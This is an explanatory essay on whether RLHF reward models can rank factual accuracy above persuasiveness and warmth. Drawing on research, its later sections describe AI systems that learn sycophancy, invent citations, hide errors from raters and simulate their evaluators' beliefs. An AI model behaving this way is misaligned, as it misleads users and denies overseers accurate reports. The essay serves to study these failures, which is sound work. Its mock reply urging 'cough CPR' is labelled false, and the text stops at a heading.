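# Whether scalar reward models can encode factual accuracy separately from persuasiveness and social acceptability

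## What is a reward model, and what would encoding accuracy separately mean?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how good the answer is. Companies that build chatbots use reward models to adjust the underlying language model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, because the reward model is trained on people's judgements of sample answers. A rater may prefer an answer because it is correct, because it sounds confident or because it is kind, but the reward model is only given the rater's preference, not the reason for it. Researchers disagree about whether a reward learned this way can represent correctness separately from those other qualities.

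### From comparisons to a score

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it, so given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over answers is called the policy. Sampling from it twice usually gives two different answers to the same prompt. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes the standard training method in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the language model on questions with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. Next, they collect preference data by having raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and they fit a reward model to these choices. Finally, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

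A rater's choice between two answers carries very little information. Some companies ask for a graded verdict. The data for early versions of Claude, for example, used an eight-point scale with no tie. But Nathan Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The instructions to raters may list several criteria. OpenAI's 2022 guide for raters of its InstructGPT model covered helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but a rater who finds one answer truer and the other kinder still has to return one verdict.

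The step from verdicts to numbers rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for either answer. A score gap of 0.405 means a 60% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%. Fitting runs the rule backwards: an algorithm adjusts the network until the scores make the recorded picks as probable as possible. As Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, points out, only differences count, so adding the same constant to all the scores changes nothing. And since raters compare answers to the same prompt, nothing in the data stops that constant from varying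 between prompts. A score of 3.1 on a medical question and a score of 3.1 on a poem need not mean the same thing.

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the body of the network turns the prompt and answer into a vector $z$, a long list of numbers. A final linear layer multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds the products to give the score, $r = z^{T}W$. The model outputs only this weighted sum, whatever information about the answer the vector contains.

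The simplest use of the score leaves the policy alone. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N answers, scores them all and returns the top one. Training changes the policy itself, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the policy that solves this trade-off exactly:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

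Training multiplies each answer's original probability, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward changes the probabilities. Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.405. At $\beta = 1$, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer become 1.5 to 1, the same as among the raters. At $\beta = 5$, they become 7.6 to 1. Six in ten raters preferred that answer, but the chatbot now gives it almost nine times in ten when choosing between the two. Best-of-N goes further and always picks the higher-scoring answer over the other when both are sampled.

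Rewards can come from human raters or from an AI judge, a second language model that scores answers against written criteria. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, uses a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model to deduct points for invalid reasoning steps, missing checks, lack of clarity and wasted effort. A separate rule gives 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.

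### Accuracy, persuasiveness and social acceptability

Factual accuracy is whether the claims in an answer are true. Persuasiveness is how well an answer convinces its reader. Social acceptability is how well it meets expectations of warmth, tact and inoffensiveness. An answer can have any one of these without the other two.

Suppose a frightened user writes that his chest hurts and that he is coughing as hard as he can, in the mistaken belief that coughing stops a heart attack. Armas (2025), in *Why 'cough CPR' doesn't work (and what to do instead)*, reports that a review for the American Heart Association's 2023 guidelines found no research on the practice, and that the right response to such symptoms is to call the emergency services at once. Full Fact's *Coughing does not protect you during a heart attack* (2023) adds that following this advice might make a person's condition worse. The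 myth plausibly comes from a hospital practice. When a patient under constant monitoring suddenly develops an abnormal heart rhythm, staff may coach the patient to cough, which can keep enough blood flowing to the brain for a few seconds until they treat the problem.

A chatbot might reply: "Incorrect. Forced expiration has no demonstrated efficacy in myocardial infarction. Contact emergency services." This is true but cold, and a panicking man who cannot follow it has little reason to drop his belief. Or it might reply: "Keep going. Cardiologists teach this in the catheter lab, because each hard cough pushes blood to the brain until the heart recovers. And stop whining." This is false and rude, but it could convince almost anyone because it cites a real hospital procedure and gives a mechanism. A third reply might be: "I'm so sorry, that sounds terrifying. The coughing is probably helping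 a bit, I think, though I really couldn't say." This is gentle but false, and too tentative to persuade anyone who did not already agree. A good answer would be accurate, persuasive and kind. It would acknowledge the man's fear, explain that the coughing advice comes from a hospital technique for a different problem, and tell him to call an ambulance immediately, then sit and rest.

Experiments confirm that accuracy and persuasiveness can change independently under training. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), reward modelling aimed at persuasion raised chatbots' persuasiveness by 2.32 percentage points and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Supervised fine-tuning of the same models raised accuracy by 4.89 points without significantly changing persuasiveness. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026),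 the only reward was how far the receiver's belief shifted. Against a stubborn receiver, the average shift a small model produced rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and on one test set its fabricated claims per game rose from about one to more than six within 100 training steps. Both experiments rewarded persuasion deliberately, so they don't establish how often ordinary preference data makes accuracy and persuasiveness diverge.

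Truth also differs from honesty, which is saying what one believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure this difference in language models. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, then pressure the model to say something else. The model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the facts, and it lies if its statement differs from its belief. A chatbot that believes the coughing myth and repeats it is honest but inaccurate. One that debunks the myth when asked neutrally, then endorses it to soothe a frightened user, is lying. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). *Representation Engineering* (2023) uses "truthful" for a model that avoids asserting falsehoods and "honest" for one that asserts what it thinks is true.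 A standard reward model can directly reward only truthfulness, because its input is a prompt and an answer, and neither contains the policy's belief.

### Three senses of "separately"

The claim that a reward model encodes accuracy separately can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

*Priority* means that a false answer never outscores a true one because of its style. In the coughing case, the curt correction must score above the gentle endorsement. Style may still decide between two true answers, so priority allows a strong preference for kindness. Whether a score meets this requirement depends on how much it rewards qualities such as warmth relative to how much it penalizes falsehood.

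*Readability* means that someone who sees the score can tell from it whether the answer is true. A simple sum of rewards can fail this test. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward with one point each for correctness, format and length. An answer that meets only one of these criteria scores 1 whichever one it is, so the training algorithm cannot distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one that is well formatted or the right length. The paper calls this profile aliasing. *STRIDE* (2026) describes the same problem in scores for long chains of reasoning, where quite different errors may receive the same value. The ambiguity in the three-point example is largely due to the equal weights. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, each of the eight possible combinations would have its own total.

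A score can give truth priority without making it readable, or the reverse. Even if every true answer to a prompt outscored every false one, a reader who saw a single score of 3.1 could not tell whether the answer was true without knowing the boundary between true and false answers for that prompt, and Bradley-Terry fitting does not fix that boundary. Conversely, if the third decimal of the score were even for true answers and odd for false ones, anyone could read the truth from the score, but a persuasive false answer could still outscore a true one.

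*Internal representation* concerns the vector inside the network, before the final sum. The network may represent truth separately from style even if the score mixes them. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), several earlier studies found that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, can decode the truth when a language model's output is wrong. Reward models are usually built from the kind of answer-writing models those studies examined, so the finding may carry over, but it would have to be tested on reward models.

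More direct evidence comes from *SparseRM* (2025), which uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. Of the ten features most useful for predicting preferences on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, four related to judging whether a statement is correct. One of these was described as "WRONG, untrue remarks". Other features responded to joking or to concluding statements, and all ten contributed to a single reward. The evidence is thin, since a feature with that description could respond more to the words people use in corrections than to falsehood itself. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the same kind of tool into a reward model so that developers can trace a score back to a few features. Identifying these features doesn't change the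 policy's training unless someone acts on them, because the standard training algorithm receives only the combined score.

### Does the fault lie in the number or in the labels?

One side of the dispute holds that a single number must blur these qualities. According to Lambert, that number reflects helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and the interface design. The classical justification for representing preferences with one number is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. It shows that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy a few axioms, including that the person can rank any two options and never ranks options in a circle. Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, where preferences drift during labelling and change with how the question is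 framed.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a formal version. An answer has $N$ qualities, the evaluation covers only $K$ of them, and the model has a limited budget of effort to divide. They prove that the qualities outside the evaluation receive less effort than the designer would want, or at best no more. They also define a distortion index for each quality that the evaluation does cover,

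$$D_i = \lambda\,\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda),$$

where $w_i$ is what the quality is worth to the designer, $r_i$ is the weight the reward gives it, and $\lambda$ is how far the reward drives the model's behaviour. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a reward that counts user satisfaction at double its worth and accuracy at half gives indices of 1.5 and 0.75, and effort moves from accuracy to satisfaction.

The proof concerns qualities that the evaluation misses. A scalar reward can cover accuracy, so the proof does not show that a single number must blur accuracy with other qualities. In Wang and Huang's sycophancy example, the evaluation covers both accuracy and satisfaction, and the distortion comes from the labels, because raters struggle to tell "correct but uncomfortable" answers from "incorrect but pleasing" ones.

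Shapira and colleagues argue that a reward learned from preferences reflects the preferences of the people who supplied them, so a systematic lean towards agreement is a statistical pattern in their feedback. If a proof checker or software tests supplied the reward, the same lean would count as an error in the checker or tests. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shares the premise that reward models absorb raters' biases and that training then amplifies them. Lambert notes in the second lecture that a developer can also train a Bradley-Terry model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The architecture, the formula and the single-number output stay the same, and only the reason for preferring one answer changes.

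Each side is right about a different sense of the word. Adding up qualities with equal weights destroys readability, however good the labels are. Priority seems to depend much more on what the labels reward, at least where someone can supply correct ones, as in mathematics or on the coughing question. Even good labels may not be enough, because a network can fit a finite set of them in more than one way. Duan and colleagues attribute some of the problems with reward models to networks that rely on surface cues such as length and phrasing. If the true answers in a training set are also the longer ones, a network can fit every label by measuring length. It would then give a high score to a long, reassuring paragraph in favour of coughing, although no rater had ever preferred one.

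## Can a single number put truth first in principle?

Set mislabelled data aside for now, and suppose that a developer can measure the accuracy $T$, persuasiveness $P$ and social acceptability $S$ of any answer exactly, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Training still needs a single reward. Combining several scores into one number is known as scalarization, and its simplest form is a weighted sum,

$$r = w_T T + w_P P + w_S S,$$

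where the weights $w_T$, $w_P$ and $w_S$ are never negative and set how much each quality counts.

### A blunt truth against a warm falsehood

For the man who is coughing to stop a heart attack, the curt correction is true but neither convincing nor kind, so suppose it scores $(T, P, S) = (1, 0.3, 0.2)$. A warmer version of the catheter-lab reply, which praises him for coughing and cites his cardiologists, is false but scores $(0, 0.9, 0.9)$. If all three weights are 1, the correction gets 1.5 and the falsehood 1.8, so training pushes the chatbot towards telling him to keep coughing. If only the weights change, to 1, 0.4 and 0.4, the correction gets 1.2 and the falsehood 0.72, so the reward favours the correction while still being a single number.

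Getting this pair right doesn't guarantee that truth has priority in every case. With weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.6 the correction still wins, by 1.3 to 1.08. But a true answer with no style at all would score 1, and a false answer with perfect style would score 1.2. The guarantee has to cover this worst case. If $T$ is always 0 or 1, the lowest score a true answer can get is $w_T$, and the highest score a false answer can get is $w_P + w_S$. Truth therefore always wins exactly when

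$$w_T > w_P + w_S.$$

Weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.4 meet this condition. False answers then score between 0 and 0.8, and true ones between 1 and 1.8. Every true answer therefore outscores every false one, and anyone who knows the weights can tell from the score whether an answer is true.

The condition works because $P$ and $S$ cannot exceed 1. If the measure of persuasiveness had no upper limit, like the raw output of another reward model, a sufficiently persuasive falsehood could outscore any true answer, however large $w_T$ was.

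The chatbot also doesn't always give the true answer when that answer scores higher. If the starting model gave the correction and the falsehood equally often, the formula from Shapira and colleagues implies that at $\beta = 1$ the trained model still tells the man to keep coughing 38% of the time. At $\beta = 5$ this falls to 8%.

### When accuracy comes in degrees

Long answers are often partly true. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and $T$ is the share of them that are true, so that accuracy moves in steps of 0.1. For one more true claim to outweigh any advantage in style, the weights must satisfy

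$$w_T\, d > w_P + w_S,$$

where $d$ is the size of a step. With style weights of 0.4 each, $w_T$ has to exceed 8. For answers with a hundred claims it has to exceed 80, and at that point the reward becomes very sensitive to mistakes in fact-checking. If $w_T$ is 81, misjudging a single claim moves the score by 0.81, which is more than the difference between the coldest possible answer and the warmest. Counting claims also treats them as equally important. A reply with nine correct facts about the heart and one instruction to keep coughing has an accuracy of 0.9.

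The required weight on accuracy grows as the steps between accuracy levels shrink. If accuracy can take any value between 0 and 1, no weight is large enough, and no other formula works either. A strict truth-first ordering ranks answers by accuracy and uses style only to break exact ties. It is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing later letters only when the earlier ones match. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that real numbers cannot represent such an ordering over continuous qualities.

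For the proof, we combine persuasiveness and acceptability into one style score $s$ between 0 and 1. Suppose that some function $u(t, s)$ gives every combination of accuracy $t$ and style $s$ a number, and that these numbers rank the combinations in the right order.

1. At any accuracy $t$, perfect style beats no style, so $u(t,1)$ is greater than $u(t,0)$. Each accuracy level therefore has its own interval of scores.
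2. A more accurate answer with no style must beat a less accurate one with perfect style, so the intervals for two different accuracy levels cannot overlap.
3. Every interval contains at least one fraction, and intervals that don't overlap contain different fractions. Each accuracy level would therefore have a fraction to itself.
4. There aren't enough fractions. It is possible to list all fractions one after another, but not all the real numbers between 0 and 1. So $u$ cannot exist.

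This argument doesn't apply to a finite set of answers, because it needs only finitely many intervals. If we sort the answers by accuracy, break ties by style, and number them from worst to best, the numbers form a reward that puts truth strictly first. A language model builds its answers from a finite vocabulary, and developers cap their length, so each prompt has a finite, though enormous, number of possible answers. Debreu's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a truth-first score for a chatbot's answers.

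Probably no one would want the strict rule anyway, since an accuracy gain of 0.001 would outweigh any amount of kindness. One way to relax it is to ignore accuracy differences smaller than 0.1 and let style decide those cases, but this can produce a circle. Suppose answer A has an accuracy of 0.50 and a style score of 0.9, answer B has 0.58 and 0.5, and answer C has 0.66 and 0.1. A beats B on style, B beats C on style, and C beats A on accuracy. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. Rounding accuracy to the nearest tenth before comparing removes the circle, but it treats 0.549 and 0.551 as a full step apart.

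### Ranking answers and ranking chatbots

Reinforcement learning raises the average reward over many prompts, and a rule that puts truth first on each prompt may fail to do so on average. With the weights still at 1, 0.4 and 0.4, a chatbot that is always right and always as curt as the correction averages 1.2. One that is always as warm and convincing as the falsehood, but right only 60% of the time, averages $0.6 + 0.72 = 1.32$. The second chatbot gets the higher average even though every true answer outscores every false answer to the same prompt, and it would do so at any accuracy above 48%.

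A policy that could choose its reply to each prompt independently would never face this trade-off, because it would give an answer that is both true and warm wherever one exists and a true one otherwise. But training a network on some prompts also changes its replies to others, and if training makes it warmer but less accurate, the average reward may rise. $w_T$ would have to exceed 52 for one percentage point of accuracy to outweigh the difference in style between these two chatbots.

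Average accuracy can also take any value between 0 and 1, even when each answer is either true or false. Debreu's obstacle therefore returns for policies, and no single number can rank all possible policies strictly by accuracy first, though a list of numbers can. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives a representation in which each option has several expected utilities in order of importance, and a later one counts only if all the earlier ones are tied. A person can therefore have a consistent ranking of uncertain prospects that no single utility function captures. This matters less for training than it seems to, because the developer needs to find a good policy, not rank all the bad ones. When the policy can choose freely for each prompt, even with the modest weights of the coughing example, the highest-scoring policy tells the truth whenever it can.

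### What comparison data leave open

A developer who sets the weights by hand knows how much each quality counts, but a reward model trained on comparisons has to infer the weights from raters' choices, which only partly determine them.

Raters' choices can determine which answer scores higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answer that most raters would choose gets the higher score, so a narrow majority for the true answer is enough to put truth first. Weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.4 correspond to 62% of raters choosing the curt correction over the warm falsehood, or 55% in the worst case, where a charmless truth competes with a perfectly charming falsehood. Whether real raters produce such majorities is an empirical question. The steeper weights for partly true answers require much more agreement. If $w_T$ is 8.1 and the style weights are 0.4, only about one rater in 1,500 would choose a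 charming answer with ten false claims over a charmless one with ten true claims. Shrinking all the weights together reduces the agreement required, but then style hardly affects raters' choices between equally accurate answers. A developer who wants such steep weights would probably have to set them directly rather than learn them from raters.

The bands, however, depend on a constant that the fitted model adds to each prompt's scores, and the comparisons do not determine that constant. Suppose the model adds 0 to the coughing question and 2 to a question about Roman history. True answers about coughing still score between 1 and 1.8, but false answers about Rome now score between 2 and 2.8. A threshold of 0.9, which separates true from false on the first question, would accept every false answer to the second. True answers still rank above false answers to the same prompt, because the constant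 raises both equally. But the developer cannot use the score to tell true from false across prompts without fixing the constant in some other way, for example by scoring a reference answer of known quality for each prompt.

The score doesn't show the weights either. A score of 1.2 could belong to the curt correction under weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.4, or to a false answer with 0.6 on each style measure under equal weights of 1. Inspecting the network doesn't directly reveal the weights, because doubling one entry of its internal vector and halving the corresponding weight in the last layer leaves every score unchanged, and a single entry may not stand for accuracy or kindness.

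More data help only if they contain the right cases. Leave persuasiveness out, and suppose that every true answer in the training set is also kind and every false one unkind, so that $S = T$ throughout. A reward of $T + 0.4S$ then gives 1.4 to the true answers and 0 to the false ones. So does a reward of $0.2T + 1.2S$. Both assign exactly the same probability to every recorded choice, and collecting a million more choices of the same kind would not distinguish them. Yet they disagree as soon as the qualities come apart:

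| Answer | $T + 0.4S$ | $0.2T + 1.2S$ |
|---|---|---|
| True and kind | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| False and unkind | 0 | 0 |
| True but unkind | 1 | 0.2 |
| False but kind | 0.4 | 1.2 |

This algebra explains how a reward model learns to measure length when the true answers in its data happen to be long. The remedy is to include answers that are true but blunt, and others that are false but warm, among the comparisons. Recovering the weights would also require measuring each answer's accuracy and kindness separately.

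Combining the rankings of several raters adds a further problem. Lambert cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem, which shows that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. With equal numbers of each comparison, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. Truth can still come first if every rater ranks every true answer above every false one. A cycle can then form among the true answers or among the false ones, but it can never put a false answer above a true one.

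### Is one reward enough?

The broader dispute over single-number rewards predates the arguments about chatbots. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that maximizing reward could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognize nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, received a reward only at the end of each game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, yet it learned to balance considerations that earlier researchers had tried to program separately.

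Silver and colleagues assume that the reward is a single number, and they note that such a number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. But their hypothesis is about which abilities emerge, and they distinguish it from the older "reward hypothesis" that rewards can represent every goal. By the squirrel argument, a chatbot rewarded for approval may well learn a great deal about what is true, since facts help it predict what a reader will accept. It doesn't follow that the chatbot will state those facts when a falsehood would earn more approval. Silver and colleagues also point out that a reward chosen to induce a particular behaviour can in principle encode any behaviour. This is closer to the present question, but it leaves open whether anyone can find the right reward.

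Critics who work on multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a list of rewards instead of one, reject the restriction to a single number. They accept that a scalar reward may be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge, but they object that a weighted sum cannot reach every sensible compromise, that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, and that a fixed combination is hard to revise. For example, a developer who finds a chatbot too blunt can change $w_S$ if the separate scores still exist, but has to build a new reward if only the total remains. Critics also argue that separate scores make failures easier to diagnose, since saying that a system maximized its reward explains very little. These are good reasons to record accuracy separately. The objection about lexicographic orderings has less force for chatbots, because Debreu's theorem doesn't apply to finite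 sets of answers.

In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) restate the case against scalar rewards for language models and call the assumption behind them the "scalar fallacy". They accept that RLHF has improved ordinary behaviour, but are concerned about cases where values conflict, people legitimately disagree or the model lacks information it needs. They argue that a weighted sum treats values as interchangeable, so a high score on one can mask a serious violation of another. This happens with equal weights in the coughing example, but not with a weight of 1 for truth and 0.4 each for persuasiveness and acceptability, where even top scores on the last two can't make up for a falsehood. The masking results from the choice of weights, or from scores with no upper limit.

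Bao and colleagues' evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the scalar reward either. In a pilot test with 91 difficult prompts, four models recognized the difficulty and handled it appropriately in only 13.7% of 364 responses, or 27.2% if partial successes are counted. The test doesn't compare models trained on one reward with models trained on several, and Bao and colleagues present it as demonstrating a gap in evaluation.

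Their mathematical objection is that weighted sums cannot recover policies in non-convex regions of the Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if no other option is better on one quality without being worse on another. For example, three answers might be scored only on accuracy and acceptability: a cold truth at $(1, 0)$, a warm falsehood at $(0, 1)$ and a half-true, fairly kind compromise at $(0.4, 0.4)$. The compromise is on the frontier, since neither of the others matches it on both qualities. But no choice of weights selects it, because if the two weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 0.4 and the better of the other two always scores at least 0.5.

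The standard reply is that a policy can randomize. A policy that gives the cold truth half the time and the warm falsehood the other half has average scores of $(0.5, 0.5)$, better than the compromise on both scores. By varying the proportions, a policy can reach any point on the straight line between the two answers' scores. The set of average scores that randomizing policies can reach is therefore convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every point on the frontier of a convex set maximizes some weighted sum. Language models sample their answers, so the reply applies to them, at least if the network is flexible enough to produce the right mixture.

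A good average does little for a frightened man who happens to get the falsehood, however. A developer may want every answer to be at least somewhat true and somewhat kind, in which case the compromise is the best of the three. A weighted sum will never rank it first, but taking the lower of the two scores as the reward will, because the compromise then gets 0.4 and the others get 0. The objection therefore applies to adding scores, which is only one way to produce a scalar.

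A weighted sum can skip over some compromises between truth and kindness, but this limitation also has little bearing on putting truth first. A truth-first rule picks the most accurate answer available and uses style to break ties. For any finite set of answers, a weighted sum with a large enough weight on truth, $w_T$, selects the same answer.

### An agent that cannot tell honesty from agreement

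Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, locate the problem in the agent that learns from the reward. Their agent can either agree with a user's mistaken belief or honestly correct it, and each reply earns approval with a fixed probability, $p_S$ for the sycophantic reply and $p_H$ for the honest one. The agent doesn't know these probabilities and tries to estimate them, but its model of the world has only one parameter, $\theta$. It assumes that agreement earns approval with probability $\theta$ and honesty with probability $1 - \theta$. It therefore cannot conceive of a user who usually likes both. If it agrees a fraction $\pi$ of the time, its best estimate is

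$$\theta^{*} = \pi\, p_S + (1 - \pi)(1 - p_H),$$

and it agrees whenever $\theta^{*}$ is above 0.5.

Suppose honesty earns approval 80% of the time and agreement 60%. An agent that has always agreed observes 60% approval and sets $\theta$, its estimate of how often agreement succeeds, to 0.6. It infers that honesty would succeed only 40% of the time, so it never tries it. An agent that has always been honest sets $\theta$ to 0.2 and stays honest. An agent with a mixed history settles into agreement if it has agreed more than 75% of the time, and into honesty if it has agreed less. If both replies usually fail, the agent switches back and forth, because it treats the failure of one as evidence for the other. Honesty is the only possible outcome when its success rate, $p_H$, is above 0.5 and that of agreement, $p_S$, is below 0.5. An agent that can estimate the two rates separately will settle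 on honesty whenever $p_H > p_S$.

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In each run, a model spent 50 rounds answering queries that contained factual errors, and it could see the results of its last ten replies. They did ten runs for each point on a ten-by-ten grid of approval probabilities. When honesty usually earned approval and agreement usually didn't, the median rate of sycophancy was close to zero in all six models. When both usually earned approval, results varied widely between runs, and when neither usually did, the models kept switching between the two.

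The pattern matches the theory, but a much simpler rule would also produce it. A model that repeats a behavior that has mostly been rewarded, and switches when it mostly hasn't, would act the same way in all four regions even if it did not represent honesty and agreement as opposites. The experiment also left the models' weights unchanged, so it shows only how they respond to a record of rewards in the prompt. Training on those rewards may affect them differently. The cut-off at 0.5 has no obvious counterpart in a reward model fitted to comparisons, because that model's scores have no natural midpoint.

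The model of Xu and colleagues suggests that a scalar reward can keep truth separate, with one qualification. All the feedback in the model is a single number, and an agent with two parameters learns from it to be honest whenever honesty earns a higher reward. Another agent fails to learn this because it has only one parameter for two facts. So even when a reward puts truth first, an agent may fail to learn honesty if it cannot represent the two facts separately.

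### One reply, one ordering

A chatbot sends one reply, so even a proposal that keeps the scores separate needs a way to choose between answers. The curt correction is more accurate than the warm falsehood but scores lower on both measures of style, so comparing them quality by quality doesn't settle which is better. A rule that settles every such pair without ranking answers in a circle is an ordering, and any ordering of a finite set of answers can be expressed by giving each answer a single number. The hard priorities that Bao and colleagues recommend are orderings, and so is a veto on false answers. Bao and colleagues also want chatbots to ask for missing information, or refer a case to a person, when answering outright would be irresponsible. But a clarifying question is also a reply, and a training method that uses rewards still has to score it against the alternatives.

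With separate scores, a developer can see that the warm falsehood won under equal weights because of its style, and can recompute every reward with new weights without asking raters again. A developer who has only the totals, 1.5 and 1.8, can do neither.

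## Do human raters reward what is true or what convinces them?

The weighted sums above use a measured accuracy $T$, which human raters cannot supply. Raters go by their own beliefs about which answer is true, and the developer sees only their choices. Those beliefs are right on most everyday questions, so it is easy to overlook that raters are not measuring accuracy.

### Labels that cannot tell truth from belief

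Suppose raters compare a true answer with a false one on each of 100 questions, and style makes no difference. They pick the true answer to 98 questions, but on the other two they believe the coughing myth and pick the false answer. Two reward models might explain these choices. One gives higher scores to true answers, and the other gives higher scores to answers that raters believe. The first predicts 98 of the choices and the second predicts all 100, so fitting favours the second.

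If the developer notices the two bad labels and deletes them, both models predict all the remaining labels. More comparisons of the same kind can't favour the model that scores truth, because both models fit the questions that raters get right and only the model that scores belief fits the ones they get wrong. Labels from people who cannot check the facts can therefore never favour truth over belief. If the labels fit both models equally well, the outcome depends on which rule the network learns more easily.

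Expert labels can favour truth on questions that ordinary raters get wrong. If a cardiologist correctly marks the answers about coughing, the developer has evidence against a model that scores answers by popular belief. But a model that scores answers by what cardiologists believe also fits the new labels, and it will be wrong wherever cardiologists are, so the same problem remains on harder questions.

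In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about things its trainers cannot observe. They called it eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem. It contrasts an honest agent, which reports its own best guess, with an "evaluation simulator", which reports whatever its evaluator would judge to be true. In one example, a system learns from an engineer's verdicts to label code as correct or faulty. The two agents agree whenever the engineer's verdict is right. If the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest agent reports it and the simulator calls the code correct.

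Their theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which earn the highest possible reward even when conditions change. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator. This second result assumes that the training method does not favor any agent over others that do equally well in training. Real networks learn some rules more easily than others, so the theorem shows that the risk exists but not how large it is. Both results are about the agent that gives the answers, but the same ambiguity arises for a reward model, which also learns from an evaluator's verdicts.

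Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy mistakes from systematic, learnable ones. Suppose raters always recognize the true answer but press the wrong button 30% of the time. True answers still win 70% of comparisons, which gives them a lead of 0.85 in the score. Now suppose nobody presses the wrong button, but 70% of raters believe the coughing myth. The falsehood gets the same lead. In both cases, more data make the lead more certain. An agent may still do best by being honest when mistakes are noisy, but when they are systematic, an agent that learns to predict them may do better by exploiting them.

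### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who believes no myths may also judge wrongly because he can't see everything he is judging. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of an AI assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log. A user who sees no message about a package may suspect a hidden failure, or may assume the assistant never tried to install it. If he is not suspicious enough, he prefers the clean log to one with an error, and training on his choices teaches the assistant to hide errors.

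In their model, the rater forms a belief about what happened from what he can see. His choices then follow the Bradley-Terry rule, with the expected value under that belief in place of the actual value. Standard training therefore rewards attempts that look good to the rater, whether or not they are good.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that cites sources. Suppose a rater values an answer with a genuine citation at 1, an answer with a fabricated citation at −1, and an answer without a citation at 0.5. He never opens citations, but assumes that 90% are genuine. Any citation is then worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$ to him, whether or not the source exists. A chatbot with no source to cite therefore scores higher by inventing one than by citing nothing, as long as the rater assumes that more than 75% of citations are genuine.

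Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If an agent is optimal under the learned reward but not under the true one, it must show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification", or both, compared with a truly optimal agent that the learned reward would not pick. Deceptive inflation means making the rater overestimate the agent's work more, and overjustification means giving up real value so that the rater underestimates it less. A chatbot that buries a correct answer under unnecessary references would be overjustifying.

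A developer who knows exactly how much the rater trusts citations may still be unable to correct for it, because the rater's choices reveal only the average value of 0.8. Values of 1 and −1 for genuine and fabricated citations produce that average, but so do 0.8 and 0.8, or 0 and 8. Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the rater's beliefs, although in some situations it disappears. They also ran small simulations with an artificial rater. In four cases, standard training failed to find the best behaviour. Training that accounted for what the rater couldn't see found it in three of those, though they attribute one success to luck.

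### A pool in which some raters check

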